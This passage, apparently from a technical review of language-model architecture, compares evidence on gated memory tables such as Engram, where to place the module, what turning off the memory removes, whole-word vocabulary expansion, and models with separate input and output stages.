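| Lngram, 23 blocks | 44.8 | 23.0 | 70.8 | 54.4 | 67.4 | 52.1 |

The shorter model still beats the baseline on average, but does worse on MMLU and PIQA. Zheng and colleagues infer that the memory replaces some local matching but can't replace deep computation in general. The MMLU result is weak support for this, since all of these models score close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

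The table lacks a baseline with 23 blocks. If removing a block lowers the ordinary model's score by only a tenth of a point, a 23-block Lngram can easily keep up with it, and the result is weak evidence for two or three layers of extra depth. The advantage may also shrink with training. After 140 billion tokens instead of 35 billion, the 24-block Lngram led by 0.38 points on a slightly different set of tests. Zheng and colleagues point out that longer training gives the baseline time to learn the local patterns with its ordinary weights.

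### Does it matter where the memory goes?

If the memory helps by saving the early blocks work, it has to be added before they do that work. Cheng and colleagues tested this by putting a single 1.6-billion-parameter memory module into each block of a 12-block model in turn. Block 1 was best, with a validation loss of 1.770, compared with 1.808 for a model without memory, which therefore had fewer parameters. Block 0 was worse than block 1, and the loss also rose as the module moved to later blocks. Their explanation is that one round of attention gives the gate enough context, while each further block before the module does work that the table could have saved. Splitting the same memory between blocks 1 and 5 lowered the loss slightly, to 1.768.

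The Qwen team at Alibaba ran nearly the same experiment and got a different answer. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), which describes a model with a similar gated lookup, it hardly matters where the module goes:

| Position of the module | Loss | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.585 | 45.4 |
| block 0 | 1.541 | 47.3 |
| block 1 | 1.541 | 47.9 |
| block 3 | 1.544 | 46.9 |
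| block 9 | 1.544 | 46.6 |
| block 14 | 1.543 | 47.4 |
| block 24 | 1.541 | 47.4 |

A module in block 24 lowers the loss as much as one in block 1, even though it comes too late to spare the early blocks any work. This is the best evidence against the idea of freed depth. Most of the benefit probably comes from information that is useful wherever it enters, such as facts or common continuations. The idea could still hold if later modules gained from a better-informed gate exactly what they lost by arriving late, but it would be quite a coincidence for the two effects to cancel to within 0.003 at every depth. The Qwen team chose block 1 because the rows can then arrive from memory while block 0 runs.

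The two experiments may still be compatible. A model with 12 blocks has few to spare, so saving one or two could matter more than in a deeper model. Running both sweeps at several depths would show whether the advantage of block 1 shrinks as models get deeper.

The Qwen team also repeated the matched comparison, removing experts to make room for the table. The loss fell slightly, from 1.202 to 1.197, when the table held a quarter of the parameters, and rose again at larger shares. Cheng and colleagues found their best loss at about the same split. But the Qwen models showed no clear gain on benchmarks, including the reasoning set BBH, where the score was 65.7 without the table and 65.5 with it. The five-point gain of Engram-27B should therefore be replicated before anyone relies much on it.

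### What moves into the tables?

Turning off a trained model's memory gives some idea of what the memory holds. When Cheng and colleagues turned off Engram-27B's memory, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on factual questions but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. They are somewhat cautious about these numbers because the model never ran without its memory during training.

The reading scores fit poorly with the claim that Engram takes over detokenization, because a model that had stopped joining word fragments would struggle to read once the table was removed. Either the ordinary blocks still join most words, or the tests contain few words that need joining, which is quite possible with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Repeating the Llama 2 7B patching experiments on split words in Engram-27B, with the memory on and off, could settle the question.

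The same pattern appears in a much larger released model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 552 billion parameters in the main network and another 196 billion in Engram tables, about a quarter of the total. When Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set those tables to zero in *Let the Gate Decide*, the model's accuracy on PopQA fell from 52.4% to 15.6%, though its wrong answers were still well formed.

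They also recorded the gates. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three fragments of "Pianoplayers". In general, the gate opened for rare names but not for common phrases. Cheng and colleagues show strong responses to phrases like "By the way" as well as to names, though they chose to display the gates that followed such patterns most closely. A large gate on a rare title could mean that the table is joining the fragments, supplying the author, or both. The collapse on PopQA shows that supplying facts is at least a large part of what the table does. In an ordinary transformer, MLPs well beyond the first few blocks probably hold many of those facts, so Engram probably takes over some of the work of later layers as well as early ones.

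*NGM* (2026) describes a module that could help separate these effects. The module builds its vectors for short sequences from a frozen model's token embeddings, without any training. Because the model's blocks were trained without this memory, any improvement must come from the added information rather than from the blocks learning different roles.

### Whole words as new tokens

Vocabulary expansion removes the need to join word fragments. Adding "mathematician" to the tokenizer as a single token requires a new row in both the embedding and the unembedding matrix. The simplest way to initialize each new row is to average the rows of the word's fragments. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) does this to enlarge a vocabulary from 65,000 tokens to about 125,000, and then trains the new rows.

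Kaplan and colleagues instead take a hidden state that decodes to the whole word and convert it into the two new rows, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. As *Defragmenting Language Models* explains, the conversion uses a rotation $T$ for each layer, fitted on words that already have their own tokens:

$$T = \arg\min_{T^\top T = I}\ \sum_w \lVert h_w\,T - E_w\rVert^2.$$

A second rotation, fitted to the rows of $W_U$, gives the output row.

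This matters most for languages that tokenizers handle badly. Qwen3's tokenizer needs about ten times as many tokens for a text in Odia, a language of eastern India, as for the same text in English. In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, *Defragmenting Language Models* reports that embedding rows initialized from hidden states scored around 20 points higher than rows with simpler starting values for several languages in non-Latin scripts, after the embeddings were trained. The method also creates tokens for the prefixes that form before the full word. When the name "Layla" is split into "L", "ay" and "la", for example, "Lay" forms in the first layer and the full name in the fifth.

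The state that the early layers build from a word's fragments can be rotated and used as an input embedding, which is good evidence that it represents the word. This doesn't show that the early blocks have less to do, because the new token still passes through all of them. If joining fragments is the main job of, say, block 2, deleting that block should harm the model's predictions less on text written with the new tokens than on the same text split into fragments. Testing this on an existing model would take little compute.

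### Models with separate ends

Some designs use separate modules for the work of the first and last layers. Byte-level models have no tokenizer, so they must build words from single bytes. In the Byte Latent Transformer (Artidoro Pagnoni and colleagues, 2024), a small encoder turns bytes into vectors for longer patches, a large transformer processes the patches, and a small decoder turns the results back into bytes. H-Net (Sukjun Hwang, Brandon Wang and Albert Gu, 2025) has the same three parts but learns where to cut the text, placing a boundary where neighbouring vectors differ strongly.

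The Byte Latent Transformer also uses hashed lookups, over sequences of bytes. In its ablations, a single encoder layer was enough once the lookups were in place, and the remaining layers helped more in the decoder. This supports part of the case for Engram, since a table of short sequences replaced computation at the input. But that computation was turning bytes into something like words, which is mostly work that a tokenizer would otherwise do.

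Looped models divide the stack differently. The one that Jonas Geiping and colleagues presented in 2025 has two blocks at the bottom, called the prelude, four in the middle that run over and over, and two at the top, called the coda. With $P$, $R$ and $C$ for the three parts and $s_0$ a random starting state,

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_{i+1} = R(e, s_i), \qquad p = C(s_r).$$

The middle can run dozens of times, and it receives the prelude's output $e$ again on each pass. This design resembles the picture of a robust middle between two specialized ends. Its success shows that a model can learn to work this way, but it doesn't establish that the ends need their own weights. Testing that would require comparing it, at the same total compute, with a model that loops all eight blocks and with versions that drop only the prelude or only the coda.

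Models can also develop something like the repeated delivery of $e$ without having it built in. The Qwen team widened the residual stream into four parallel branches and let each block set how much it read from each. In a 20-block model, one branch came to hold mostly the output of block 0 and carried it to the upper half. Block 0's token-mixing output rose from 2% to 14% of the input to block 15's attention. All five checkpoints they examined had exactly one such branch. These percentages measure the length of the vectors, not their effect on the prediction, but they suggest that later blocks benefit from a clean copy of the first block's output.

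### Can anything replace the last layers?

Researchers have studied the output end much less. The Byte Latent Transformer's decoder seems to need more layers than its encoder. This might be because output work is harder to move to another component, but the decoder also has to write several bytes for each patch, one after another, rather than only prepare a single vector for the unembedding. H-Net also changes both ends at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of its decoder.

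The module in block 24 of the Qwen model comes closer, because a table that late in the stack could supply common continuations directly, which is part of what prediction neurons do. The loss figures don't show whether it took over that work or added facts that the model lacked. A first step toward finding out would be to count the prediction and suppression neurons above the module, with and without it. The comparison of output layers by Luo and colleagues leaves the same question open, since a lower loss doesn't show that the last blocks do less work.

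DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is evidence that a model's upper blocks don't need to run in full on every token. In the upper half of its 40 blocks, long-range attention uses keys and values computed from the lower half's output, so most prompt tokens can skip much of the upper half's computation. Each upper block still attends to its own states for nearby tokens. DeepSeek reports that this design removes nearly half the computation needed to process a prompt and performs about as well as the ordinary arrangement. Csordás and colleagues had found that skipping late layers at earlier positions in Llama 3.1 70B hardly affected later positions, and DeepSeek's model works well with such skipping built in. But the upper half still runs in full at every position where the model generates a token, so no other component has taken over its work there.

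A fair test for the output end would follow the one for Engram. It would replace the last one or two blocks of a model with a richer output layer that uses the same number of parameters and the same compute, then train the original and modified models on the same text. If the last blocks mainly adjust confidence and suppress unlikely tokens, the modified model might well match the original. If those blocks also use attention to determine the next word, the modified model should do worse, especially where that word depends on something many tokens back.
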